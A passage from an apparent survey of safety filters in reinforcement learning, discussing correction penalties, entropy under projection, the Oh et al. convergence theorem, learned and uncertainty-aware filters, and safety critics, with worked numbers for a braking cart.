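
### Penalties and safe starts

The same table gives reason to doubt penalties for corrections. With the exact derivative, removing the penalty lowered success a little in the most familiar environment but raised it from 61.4% to 76.2% in the least familiar one, so fewer interventions don't always make a better policy. One guess is that a policy trained to avoid corrections learns to keep clear of obstacles in layouts it knows, which would help less in new ones.

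In most other experiments, a penalty helped. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied the penalty in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using PPO and a predictive safety filter on a simulated quadrotor and a small real drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. The drone had to follow a path within a permitted region. They tested three changes to ordinary training, separately and together: filtering the actions during training, subtracting a penalty for each correction, and starting every episode in a state that the filter can handle.

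For the third change, the program draws random starting states until the filter finds a plan for one. A cart that starts 1 m from the wall and moves toward it at 3 m/s needs 2.25 m to stop, so it will crash whatever the filter does. Such an episode would break the guarantee, and the policy would learn little from it about states where a crash is avoidable.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that these changes reduced chattering and the amount of data needed, prevented violations during training, and improved the final performance with the filter on. A policy trained without the filter or any penalty for violations followed the path badly once the filter was added, because the filter kept having to correct its actions. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly.

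A constant penalty for every correction makes unsafe proposals worse than safe ones, but it leaves proposals of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 equally bad. A penalty that grows with the correction removes this aliasing. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalizing the square of the correction, although Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty helped.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that penalizing corrections need not change which policy is best, since an optimal policy never proposes an action that the filter would correct. This holds for a policy that can settle on one action. Soft actor-critic keeps some spread around its mean action, so near a limit it continues to be penalized for corrections unless it moves the mean further inside. A large penalty therefore makes its policy more cautious than the filter requires, and the cart might stop well short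 of the loading mark.

### Counting the entropy of proposals

With a filter, the entropy term, which TD3 lacks, could also measure the randomness of either the proposed actions or the executed ones. The executed actions would be the natural choice, but after projection they no longer have an ordinary probability density. If 27% of the proposals end up at exactly 0.93, that single point holds 27% of the probability, so the density there is infinite and the usual entropy formula gives minus infinity.

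Kasaura and colleagues worked around this for a different kind of projection, which moves an unsafe proposal in a straight line towards a chosen point inside the safe range until it reaches the boundary. They calculated the entropy separately for the interior and the boundary, then added the two. They acknowledge that the weight given to the boundary is arbitrary. They thought combining soft actor-critic with projection to the nearest safe action might be infeasible if the program has to track the density of executed actions, because this projection can map whole regions of proposals to a single point.

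The simple alternative is to count the entropy of the proposed actions. The standard algorithm does this automatically when it treats the filter as part of the environment. Cinun and Hu also count the entropy of proposed actions, although their critic evaluates executed ones.

Because of this choice, the entropy bonus doesn't discourage the cart from entering states where only one action is safe. This is an inference from the algorithm's objective; none of these papers reports it. Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where full braking is the only safe action. The policy can propose accelerations uniformly from −2 to 2, and the filter will turn every one of them into −2. The learner is still rewarded for the entropy of its proposals, which is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the same as it would be far from the wall. The executed action is always −2, so its entropy is minus infinity. An entropy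 bonus on executed actions would discourage the cart from getting into this state, as Massiani and colleagues argue for policies that choose among safe actions only.

The entropy bonus may even attract the cart to states where the filter replaces every action with full braking. Where precision matters, a policy with the usual standard deviation of 0.18 m/s² has an entropy of about −0.30. Where the filter determines the action, the learner can act more randomly without affecting the cart, and it collects 1.68 more entropy per step. At the temperature of 0.13 that went with this standard deviation, ten steps of full braking earn about 2 units of extra reward. To the learner, such a state resembles the "bad" state in Zhang, Chang and Gao's toy problem. The cart would stay safe, but it might waste time in emergency braking if the task's own reward were small.

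Automatic tuning uses an entropy target that is averaged over states, so the policy can meet part of it with proposals that never reach the motors. Suppose the filter fully determines the action in 20% of the states that the program draws from its buffer, and the policy proposes actions uniformly there. The policy would then meet the usual target with a standard deviation of only about 0.12 m/s² in the remaining states, instead of 0.18. The learner would therefore explore less in the states where its choices have an effect.

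A designer who wants to count the entropy of the executed actions can use a filter that maps different proposals to different actions. Kasaura and colleagues proposed *radial squashing*, which uses a tanh function to pull every proposal towards the centre of the safe range. At 1.3 m and 2 m/s, proposals of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 would become 0.61, 0.76 and 0.84. The density of the executed actions stays finite, and the program can correct for the squashing as it already does for the tanh in the standard policy.

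Radial squashing worked about as well as projection with stored proposals on many tasks but much worse on some. On the cheetah with a power limit, it scored 7,904, compared with 9,448 for projection. On an arm whose torque limit depended on its position, it scored −2.3, compared with 18.2. Kasaura and colleagues don't settle on a reason. Avoiding states with few permitted actions can't be the whole explanation, because radial squashing also did worse on an arm whose limit was the same in every state.

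Penalising the filter's corrections also restores the policy's incentive to keep its distance from the wall. In the state where only full braking is safe, uniform proposals would incur an average penalty of 5.3 per step at $w = 1$. The policy can reduce this by proposing accelerations close to −2, but it loses entropy by doing so. At a temperature of 0.2, the best compromise is worth −0.19 per step, compared with +0.28 far from the wall, where the filter allows any acceleration. The penalty therefore provides some of the incentive that executed entropy would have provided, but it adds another weight to tune.

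## Whether a filtered learner can reach the best safe policy

A learner can improve steadily behind a filter and still end up with a worse policy than the best safe one. Oh and colleagues argue that filtering does not inherently cause this. According to their theorem, a learner behind a perfect filter can do as well as the best policy that never fails. Researchers have commonly assumed that a filter makes the final policy worse, because it restricts what the learner can try.

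### Filtering a policy that ignored the filter

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, studied a learner that disregards the filter, which then projects its actions onto the safe ones. The resulting policy is safe but generally isn't the best safe policy, because the safe action nearest to the proposed action may not have the highest value among the safe actions.

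Suppose the cart has two motors, which contribute accelerations $x$ and $y$, and the critic's estimate is

$$Q(x,y) = -(x+y-2)^2 - 0.1(x-y)^2.$$

The cart should accelerate at 2 m/s² in total, with the motors sharing the work about equally, so the best action is 1 m/s² from each. Suppose the first motor is hot and the filter limits it to 0.2. Projection lowers $x$ to 0.2 and leaves $y$ at 1, which has a value of −0.70. The best safe action also raises $y$ to 1.65, so that the second motor makes up most of the difference, and has a value of −0.23.

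Gros and colleagues proved that choosing the safe action with the highest value gives the best safe policy, provided that the critic's values are correct for all safe actions. These values must be calculated as if only safe actions will be taken in later steps too. A critic trained without this restriction overestimates the value of states from which the cart could collect a high reward only by taking an action the filter forbids.

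They also found a way to keep projection when the policy is random and learns from a policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they turn out better than average. The learner has to adjust the probability of the action it proposed according to the result of the action that was executed. An on-policy learner does this automatically if the filter is part of its environment and the learner records its own proposals. The paper's only experiment is a small simulation with two state variables.

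Gros and colleagues did not investigate how much reward is lost without these corrections, but said the loss probably depends on the problem. Their objection applies to a learner that doesn't take the filter into account. Oh and colleagues cite the Gros paper as an example of the view that safety constraints limit final performance, but Gros and colleagues are less pessimistic, since they also propose remedies.

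### Earlier convergence results

The idea behind the theorem predates it. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues pointed out that a shield and its environment together form another ordinary decision problem, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on this one. They attached two conditions. If the shield picks substitutes at random, the probabilities must not change over time. The learner must also see any memory the shield uses, such as the timer for a valve that has to stay open for three seconds. Otherwise, the same proposal in what looks like the same state could have different results.

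A learner guaranteed to converge to the best safe policy eventually may not reach it in a training run of limited length. In one grid-world experiment, a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. The learner could submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the optimal path. Learners that submitted one action or received penalties settled on a longer path.

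In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues proved a result closer to the later theorem. If an algorithm converges to the best policy in an environment, adding their safety check makes it converge to the best safe policy. The check replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. They tested it with PPO on images, using a separate object detector to locate the hazards.

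In one of their examples, which is nearly the same as the cart, a point moves along a line and has to stop before an obstacle. With the cart's numbers, their condition gives the same limit on acceleration, except that it first subtracts an allowance for errors in the measured distance. With an allowance of 10 cm, the strongest acceleration permitted at 1.3 m and 2 m/s drops from 0.93 m/s² to zero. If the loading mark is 5 cm from the wall, the cart can never reach it. The learner then finds the best policy that passes the check, but with an exact distance measurement, the cart could safely do better.

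Oh and colleagues say that neither this work nor other earlier work identifies the largest safe set. Their theorem adds this by comparing the filtered learner with every policy that never fails, not just with the policies that a particular check accepts.

### The theorem

The theorem involves two decision problems. The *safety-critical* problem is to maximise expected return among policies with zero probability of ever entering the failure set. In the *filtered* problem, the filter is part of the environment, so the learner may propose any action, and the reward and next state result from the executed action $\phi(s,a)$.

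Oh and colleagues make four main assumptions:

1. A perfect filter exists, and it doesn't change over time.
2. Every training episode starts in the largest safe set.
3. The dynamics and the reward rule don't change over time.
4. Rewards are bounded.

The theorem then has three parts. First, the machine stays in the largest safe set throughout training, whatever the learner does. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem. Third, if a policy's return in the filtered problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then that policy, run through the same filter, is safe and has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

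The safety claim follows from the induction argument for filters in general. The convergence claim is almost immediate, because the filtered problem is itself an ordinary problem with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. The optimality claim takes more work. Let $V$ be any guess at the value of each state. One step of improvement in the filtered problem replaces it with

$$\max_{a}\ \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\},$$

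where $a$ ranges over all proposals. In the safety-critical problem, the corresponding step is

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}.$$

At 1.3 m and 2 m/s, the cart's learner can propose any acceleration from −2 to 2. The filter leaves proposals between −2 and 0.93 unchanged and maps the rest into that range, so every acceleration in the range remains available. Both formulas therefore take the maximum over the same set of executed actions, and they give the same result in every state.

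Each step also shrinks the difference between any two guesses, from at most $D$ in every state to at most $\gamma D$. Repeated steps therefore converge to the same answer from any starting guess. The two problems use the same step, so they have the same answer, which is the best achievable value.

Finally, a policy gets the same return in reality as in training, because the filter turns the same proposals into the same executed actions in both cases. A shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in the filtered problem is therefore also a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in the safety-critical one. This argument fails if someone removes the filter after training, since the theorem applies to the policy and the filter together.

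The proof holds for any perfect filter, whether it substitutes full braking or the nearest safe action. It covers a learner that records its proposed actions, as in Oh and colleagues' diagram of the method. A learner that records executed actions receives different data, so the convergence claim doesn't automatically apply to it.

The convergence claim also depends on the conditions of the proof it relies on. Typically, the learner must try every action in every state often enough, and its updates must shrink at a suitable rate, as Oh and colleagues mention in their appendix. Soft actor-critic with neural networks has no general convergence proof for the claim to rely on. Even for an algorithm that has one, the theorem doesn't specify how many steps convergence takes, and Oh and colleagues leave learning speed to future work.

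### A simulated car behind two filters

Oh and colleagues used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The policy chooses the torques on the car's two driven wheels. In the goal task, the reward is proportional to how much closer the car gets to the goal in each step, with a bonus for reaching it. In the circle task, the reward is higher the faster the car drives round the circle and the closer it stays to the line, but a car that goes too fast can drift into the surrounding wall.

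Oh and colleagues trained soft actor-critic without a filter, with a value-based filter, which relies on a network's estimate of safety, and with a rollout-based filter. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and rejects the action if the car doesn't slow almost to a stop within those steps. They also compared these methods with CPO, the constrained algorithm that checks each update against a cost budget. The table shows the results after the same number of steps for each method.

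| Method | Violations, goal | Violations, circle | Return, goal | Return, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | none | none | about equal to no filter | highest |
| Value-based filter | some | some | about equal to no filter | about equal to no filter |
| No filter | second most | most | – | – |
| CPO | most | second most | much lower | very low |

Oh and colleagues also trained CPO for longer. It eventually matched the other methods on the goal task and unfiltered soft actor-critic on the circle task.

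With the rollout-based filter, the learner's performance on the circle task also levelled off after far fewer steps. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward in this task encourages driving that leads an unfiltered car to crash, while the filter lets the car keep collecting useful data. On the goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter had less to prevent and learning was not much faster.

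These results are good evidence that a filter need not harm learning, but weaker evidence for the theorem. Nobody calculated the best safe return on either task, so nobody knows how close the filtered policies came to it. Beating the unfiltered learner doesn't show that they came close. An unfiltered learner can follow any safe policy, so its best possible return is at least as high as the best safe return. If it scored lower than the filtered learner on the circle task, it must have levelled off before finding its best policy.

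Neither filter was perfect. The value-based one let some unsafe actions through, and the rollout-based one also rejects safe actions whenever its learned fallback can't stop the car. The experiments therefore suggest that the conclusion can hold approximately when the main assumption holds approximately.

The comparison with CPO is less fair than it looks. The paper says all methods had the same model capacity, but its appendix lists 64 units per hidden layer for CPO and 256 for the others. The step counts also leave out the two million steps used to train the safety policy that both filters use.

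### What a stricter filter costs

A filter that blocks some safe actions as well as all unsafe ones can exclude the best safe policy. The proof still works with the filter's allowed actions in place of the safe actions, as long as the filter leaves allowed actions unchanged and replaces any other action with an allowed one. The learner can then reach the best policy that the filter allows, and any permanent loss is the gap in performance between that policy and the best safe one.

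This gap can be calculated for the cart. Suppose it starts at rest 3 m from the wall and has to stop at a loading mark 5 cm from the wall. The reward is 1 for each step at the mark and 0 elsewhere. The table compares a perfect filter with barrier filters at two gains, assuming the cart drives as fast as each filter allows and ignoring the length of the control step.

| Filter | Time to the mark | Best return at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
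|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.43 s | 78 |
| Barrier, gain 5 | 2.45 s | 78 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 4.4 s | 64 |

With a gain of 5, the filter only trims the cart's top speed, and the loss is negligible. With a gain of 1, the cart's speed near the wall in metres per second can't be much more than its distance from the wall in metres, so it moves slowly over the last half metre. More training can't recover the missing 14 units. A designer may still want the lower gain for a gentler approach, but a fair comparison would then penalize harsh braking in the reward.

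Uncertainty about the machine also makes filters stricter, but this added strictness can decrease as data accumulates. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use recorded transitions, rather than a known model, to compute a range for each unknown probability that contains the true value with high confidence. The designer sets the largest acceptable probability of a violation, and the shield applies this limit using the worst-case probabilities within the ranges.

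Their shield gives the learner a violation budget to distribute. In each state, the learner may randomise over actions in any way that keeps the worst-case expected budget for the next state no larger than the current one. In the earlier example, a fast approach to the mark crashes 20% of the time and a slow one never does. If the designer accepts a 1% chance of a crash, and the data only show that the fast approach crashes between 10% and 40% of the time, the shield allows it in 2.5% of episodes. Once the data establish that the risk is 20%, the shield allows it in 5%, whereas a filter that had to permit or forbid the fast approach outright would always forbid it.

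Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for a finite model with these ranges, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case. An earlier shield for such models expands a list of allowed actions in each state, and they describe it as sound but overly conservative. In their experiments, returns recovered as the number of samples grew. Their guarantee allows a chosen risk of failure, so it doesn't meet the zero-failure standard of Oh and colleagues, but it extends the idea of a minimally restrictive filter to cases where some risk is acceptable.

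### Reward lost to entropy

The optimality claim concerns return alone, but soft actor-critic at a fixed temperature maximises return plus entropy. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that entropy regularisation leads to a new optimal policy that "might not be optimal" for the original reward. Even with perfect convergence and a perfect filter, soft actor-critic would reach this new optimum, so the $\varepsilon$ in the theorem would not shrink to zero.

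When the number of actions $n$ is finite, the loss has a simple limit. The entropy of a choice among $n$ actions lies between 0 and $\ln n$, so the entropy bonus over the whole discounted future lies between 0 and $\alpha \ln n/(1-\gamma)$. The policy with the best total of return and bonus can't have a lower total than the policy with the best return. Its return can therefore fall short by at most

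$$\frac{\alpha \ln n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a temperature of 0.1, ten actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss could be as large as 23. (This figure is calculated from the definitions, and Oh and colleagues don't give one.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the learner could lose almost a quarter of it.

The loss can come close to the limit. Suppose the learner can settle in one of two safe places. In the first, one action earns 1 per step and the other nine earn −10. In the second, all ten actions earn 0.78. The best return is 100 in the first place and 78 in the second, but acting at random in the second adds an entropy bonus of 23. The ideal entropy-seeking policy therefore almost always chooses the second place and gives up about 22 units of return. The filter does not intervene, because both places are safe.

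A filter can also remove such a loss. Suppose the first place's nine bad actions were unsafe and the filter replaced each with the good one. The learner could then propose all ten actions at random and still earn 1 per step. It would collect the full entropy bonus there too, and so would choose the better place.

The limit is proportional to the temperature and falls to 2.3 at a temperature of 0.01. For continuous actions, the argument gives no limit, because a policy that always takes exactly the best action has an entropy of minus infinity. Automatic tuning keeps the entropy target fixed, so some loss can remain however long training lasts.

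The size of that loss depends on how the filter chooses substitutes, even though the theorem applies equally to all perfect filters. With the cart again at 1.3 m and 2 m/s, the limit is 0.93 m/s². If the value of an executed acceleration $a$ is $-2(a-1.5)^2$, the best safe acceleration is 0.93 m/s², with a value of −0.65. A policy that always proposes exactly 0.93 m/s² gets this value with either substitution rule, but a policy with the usual standard deviation of 0.18 m/s² can't propose the same acceleration every time.

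If the filter projects, the policy can aim well above the limit, nearly every proposal becomes 0.93, and the policy's average value is still about −0.65. If the filter substitutes full braking, each proposal over the limit is worth −24.5, so the policy has to aim below the limit. The best mean is then about 0.52, with an average value of −2.26. Switching off the randomness after training and using the mean alone would raise the value to −1.92. To reach −0.65, the learner would have to reduce its spread during training and move its mean closer to the limit.

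## Filters that rest on uncertain or learned knowledge

A filter with a wrong model can let the cart crash, as it did on the wet floor. Suppose the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in the model. A cart moving at 2 m/s, 1 m from the wall, is just inside the filter's safe set, but it needs 1.25 m to stop and hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. Premise 2 (a safe set known in advance) and premise 3 (a good enough model) fail together because the designers computed the safe set from the model.

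### A margin for bounded error

If engineers know that the brakes never deliver less than 1.6 m/s², they can compute the safe set for that worst case, and the guarantee is certain again. But a cart with good brakes then has to stay 1.25 m from the wall at 2 m/s, even though it could stop in 1 m.

It is tempting to keep the old safe set and add a margin to the filter's one-step check instead. With $\hat f$ for the model's prediction, the discrete barrier condition becomes

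$$h(\hat f(s,a)) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(s) + \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest error in $h$ that one step can cause. On the cart, $h = d - v^2/4$. The model predicts that full braking leaves $h$ unchanged, but with the weak brakes one step from 2 m/s reduces it by 3.8 cm, so 4 cm is a sufficient margin at this speed.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.9$ and the cart is at 1.05 m, moving at 2 m/s, where $h$ is 5 cm. The condition requires a predicted $h$ of at least 4.5 cm, and full braking passes with 5 cm. After the step, the real $h$ is 1.2 cm, which is still positive, as intended. But the condition now requires a predicted $h$ of at least 4.1 cm, and the highest prediction for any action is 1.2 cm, so no action passes. The cart brakes fully and still hits the wall at 0.8 m/s.

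The margin covers the error of each step, but the errors add up while the cart is stopping. A one-step margin therefore guarantees safety only if every reachable state has an action that passes the check. The safe set for the weakest brakes meets this condition because full braking always keeps the cart inside it.

### Letting data set the margin

Designers often don't know in advance how weak a cart's brakes could be, but the cart can measure its own braking strength. Suppose the true strength is 1.9 m/s² and each braking step gives a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². A cautious filter could use the average measurement minus three standard errors. If the average is 1.9 m/s², nine measurements give a bound of 1.6 m/s² and a stopping distance of 1.25 m from 2 m/s. A hundred measurements reduce that distance to 1.10 m. More data cannot safely reduce it below 1.05 m, the stopping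 distance at the true braking strength.

A *Gaussian process* extends this idea from one number to a whole function. It uses recorded steps to predict the next state for any state and action, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2018) combines a Gaussian process with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The Gaussian process gives a range for the dynamics model's error, and the reachability computation finds the largest set that is safe under the worst error in that range. More data usually narrows the range, which makes the filter less restrictive.

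Their filter also intervenes when new measurements contradict the model. Suppose the cart has a hundred measurements averaging 1.9 m/s² when the floor gets wet, and the next ten average 1.5. Pooling all 110 would give a bound of 1.78 m/s², far too high. But the average of ten measurements should be within about 0.3 m/s² of the true value, so the drop of 0.4 is a warning that the old data no longer apply.

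*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as stability. The designer supplies a Lyapunov function, whose value is like the height of a ball in a bowl. In any region where the controller provably lowers this value at every step, the machine moves towards its target and can't leave the region. As data reduce the uncertainty in the Gaussian process model of the machine's dynamics, the method can verify a larger region.

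Guarantees from Gaussian processes are probabilistic. With probability $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie within the model's bounds everywhere and throughout training, and the safety proof applies. Otherwise the guarantee does not hold. The value of $\delta$ depends on the *kernel*, the designer's assumption about how similarly the machine behaves in similar states. If the designer assumes gradual change, the model will give tight bounds for the floor between two dry measuring points even if there is a patch of ice there.

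### Exploring in order to relax the filter

A learner that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to relax its filter. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) criticises safety filters for this reason, saying they can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't answer this criticism, because it assumes a perfect filter that never changes.

ActSafe chooses whole policies instead of correcting single actions, so it isn't strictly a filter. It keeps a set of models consistent with the data so far and calculates each policy's expected total cost under the worst of them. It allows only policies whose pessimistic estimate is within the cost budget.

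Within this set, the first phase of training ignores the reward. Let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the model's uncertainty about the next state. ActSafe picks the policy $\pi$ and the plausible model $f$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma(s_t, \pi(s_t))\|\Big],$$

so it runs the permitted policy from which it could learn most. This step is optimistic, because it assumes whichever plausible model promises the most informative run. The cart might brake hard 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where even brakes of 0.7 m/s² would stop it in time, and use the measurement to justify a faster approach later. The second phase maximises reward under the same pessimistic limit on cost.

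As and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. They assume smooth dynamics that suit the kernel, Gaussian noise and a starting set of policies known to be safe. The guarantee limits only the average cost, as in the work of Liu and colleagues on constrained learning. They also proved that ActSafe eventually finds a policy close to the best one it can reach by safely expanding the starting set.

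ActSafe's theory is far from practical. To add a policy to the safe set, ActSafe compares it with one already there, and the allowance for the difference grows with the square of the episode's length. For the cart with 100 steps per episode and 0.01 of the budget to spare, ActSafe could add a policy whose actions differ uniformly from the existing one's only if the difference changed the next state by no more than about a millionth of the noise's standard deviation. The bound on the number of episodes contains the sixth power of the episode length, which is $10^{12}$ for 100 steps. The practical version by As and colleagues skips the comparison and checks each policy's pessimistic cost directly.

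On a simulated pendulum and on CartPole, a cart that balances a pole, ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration, whereas a version that relied on the average model did. ActSafe's pessimism also lowered its final reward.

For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differed. This version had far fewer violations than other methods on simulated navigation tasks, but only experiments support its safety. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions match and the estimated uncertainty is small. As and colleagues also gave every method 200,000 initial steps without a penalty for unsafe behaviour, because they considered it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network.

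### Learning the filter and the policy together

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an actual filter. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains an ensemble of seven neural networks to predict the machine's next state, and treats this model as certain where the networks' predictions agree closely enough. It then trains a filter inside the model, without risk to the machine, and counts leaving the certain region as a failure, as it does a fall.

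The filter is itself a policy. In each state it makes a straight cut through the range of actions and permits only the actions on one side. It outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1. The direction of $u$ sets the orientation of the cut, and its length sets how much the cut removes. For a machine with one motor, the length is exactly the share of the range that the filter forbids. At 1.3 m and 2 m/s, the cart's ideal filter would output −0.27, which forbids the top 27% of accelerations. A single cut can't describe every set of safe actions, and Eisele and colleagues leave more general machines to future work.

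The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and certain. A failure costs $1/(1-\gamma)$ and ends the run. A run that fails after $T$ steps therefore has the value

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is −100 for an immediate failure, about 0 for a failure after 69 steps, and 100 for no failure at all. A small penalty on the length of $u$ keeps the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

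Training then proceeds in rounds. The control policy learns with the filter in place, both in the model and on the machine. It records its proposed actions and receives a penalty for each correction, while the ensemble learns from the executed actions. The new data enlarge the certain region, so the next filter can be less strict. Because Dyna-SAuR retrains both policies from scratch in each round, the filter stays fixed while the control policy trains, as the convergence theorem of Oh and colleagues requires.

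Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In their version of CartPole, the cart has to leave its balanced position and stop at 4.1, close to the end of the track at 4.8. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. On both CartPole and Walker, a two-legged robot with six motors, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. One of these, an earlier model-based learner without protection, earned more reward on both tasks.

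These results are empirical, and Eisele and colleagues don't prove that the learned filter is safe. They define safety as a high probability of surviving for a limited time, because they allow noise of any size and so can't rule out failure forever. In one CartPole training run, they checked the model on two-dimensional slices of the state space. Every state-action pair that counted as certain had a one-step prediction error below 0.01, which is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate works on a small system.

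The failure counts also exclude the collection of the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needs. Eisele and colleagues collected this data with a stabilising controller and frequent random actions, without any safety constraints. They used 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, and gave the other methods equally long uncounted starts. Four million steps is 25 times as long as the Minitaur's entire training in 2018. On Walker the return hardly rose from one round to the next, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the certain region is hard to enlarge efficiently when the machine has many state variables.

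### A learned barrier for soft actor-critic

A barrier filter is quick to compute when the next state depends linearly on the action. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, obtain this property by learning a *Koopman model*. It describes the machine by a longer list of numbers $z$, here the original state variables and 32 functions of them, chosen so that the list changes almost linearly:

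$$z' = Az + Ba + r.$$

The program fits the matrices $A$ and $B$ to 10,000 steps of random actions, and $r$ is the remaining error. If the barrier is also linear, $h = c^\top z + d_0$, only the part of the error along $c$ affects safety. Kushwaha and Biron set the margin $\rho$ to the 95th percentile of $|c^\top r|$ over another 2,000 steps, and use the margin condition from the cart example with $\lambda = 0.9$.

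They proved that, with this filter, soft actor-critic can't leave the safe set if the margin covers every error and some action always passes the check. The weak-brake cart shows that the second condition can fail while the first holds. When no action passes, their program relaxes the check as little as possible and continues without the guarantee. A margin set at the 95th percentile of the errors doesn't meet the first condition, because one error in twenty exceeded it even on the calibration data.

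Kushwaha and Biron also give a probabilistic version. If future errors come from the same distribution as the calibration errors, a suitable percentile of the calibration errors will bound the next error with any chosen probability below 1. They acknowledge that learning generally breaks this assumption, because the policy changes and takes the machine to different states.

Even without that problem, the guarantee is hard to extend from one step to a whole episode. To hold for two barriers over 1,000 steps with 98% probability, the margin must cover each error with 99.999% probability. With 2,000 calibration steps, the formula then gives an infinite margin, and a finite one would take about 100,000. A larger margin makes the condition stricter, so no action could pass with an infinite one, although the paper says the condition would become trivial.

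The table compares ordinary soft actor-critic with the filtered version after training, averaged over three runs. A violation is a step outside the limits on position for CartPole, height for the quadrotor and forward speed for the two running robots.

| Task | Margin | Violations, no filter | Violations, filter | Return, no filter | Return, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% | 88.5 | 88.6 |
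| CartPole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 196.0 | 195.5 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 195.8 | 170.6 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | 3,803 | 2,607 |
| Cheetah | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | 7,741 | 2,290 |

The filter worked where the margin was small. But on the quadrotor's tracking task, a simple reward penalty did nearly as well, with 0.7% violations and a higher return of 192.7. On Walker, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic had only 3.3% violations and a slightly higher return than the filtered version.

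The margins are large for the running robots because a linear model can't reproduce the abrupt changes in speed when their feet hit the ground. When a robot is well over the speed limit, the filter's check probably fails because no action can pass it. At Walker's lowest reported value of $h$, −7.81, the condition requires the next value to be at least −0.08, and few robots could slow down that much in one step. Kushwaha and Biron say instead that the filter switches off, because the right-hand side of the condition becomes negative and any action then passes. I don't think this is right, because the frequent relaxations they report on these tasks fit better with a check that no action could pass.

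The zeros for CartPole come from test episodes of the finished policy. The lowest $h$ per episode started at or below zero and rose above it during the first 20,000 training steps, which suggests that the cart left its limits early on. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives a typical lowest $h$ of 1.94 for a cart that may move only 0.2 m either way, and it lists the same average cost, 9.6, for the filtered and unfiltered learners on the balancing task. The CartPole result therefore needs an independent check.

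### Filters learned from failures

A designer can also do without a model and train a *safety critic* to estimate the chance of a future violation. A standard training target resembles that of the ordinary critic, with failure in place of reward:

$$Q_F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 \text{ if } s' \in F, \text{ otherwise } \gamma_F\, Q_F(s',a')\,\big].$$

The filter executes the proposed action if $Q_F(s,a)$ is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, and otherwise substitutes another. The discount factor $\gamma_F$ sets how far ahead the critic looks. If the cart accelerates when it is at 1.3 m and moving at 2 m/s, it crashes on the eighth braking step afterwards. A correct critic's value for this acceleration is 0.92 with $\gamma_F = 0.99$ but only 0.06 with $\gamma_F = 0.7$, so in the second case a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would execute the acceleration and the cart would crash.

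A safety critic must be trained on failures before it can predict them. If the data contain none, $Q_F = 0$ everywhere satisfies the equation exactly, and the filter allows every action.

In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues train the safety critic beforehand, then use it to restrict the policy while the policy learns a new task. *Recovery RL* (2020), by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, adds a second policy that aims only to reduce risk and takes over when the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. Both methods have strong experimental results, including some on real hardware, according to As and colleagues.

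*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic to err towards overestimating danger, which matters most for actions with little data. Its guarantee limits the probability that an update produces a policy that breaks the safety constraint. The evidence that the other two are safe is empirical. The critic's estimates remain inexact in all of these approaches, and the value-based filter that Oh and colleagues tested let some unsafe actions through.

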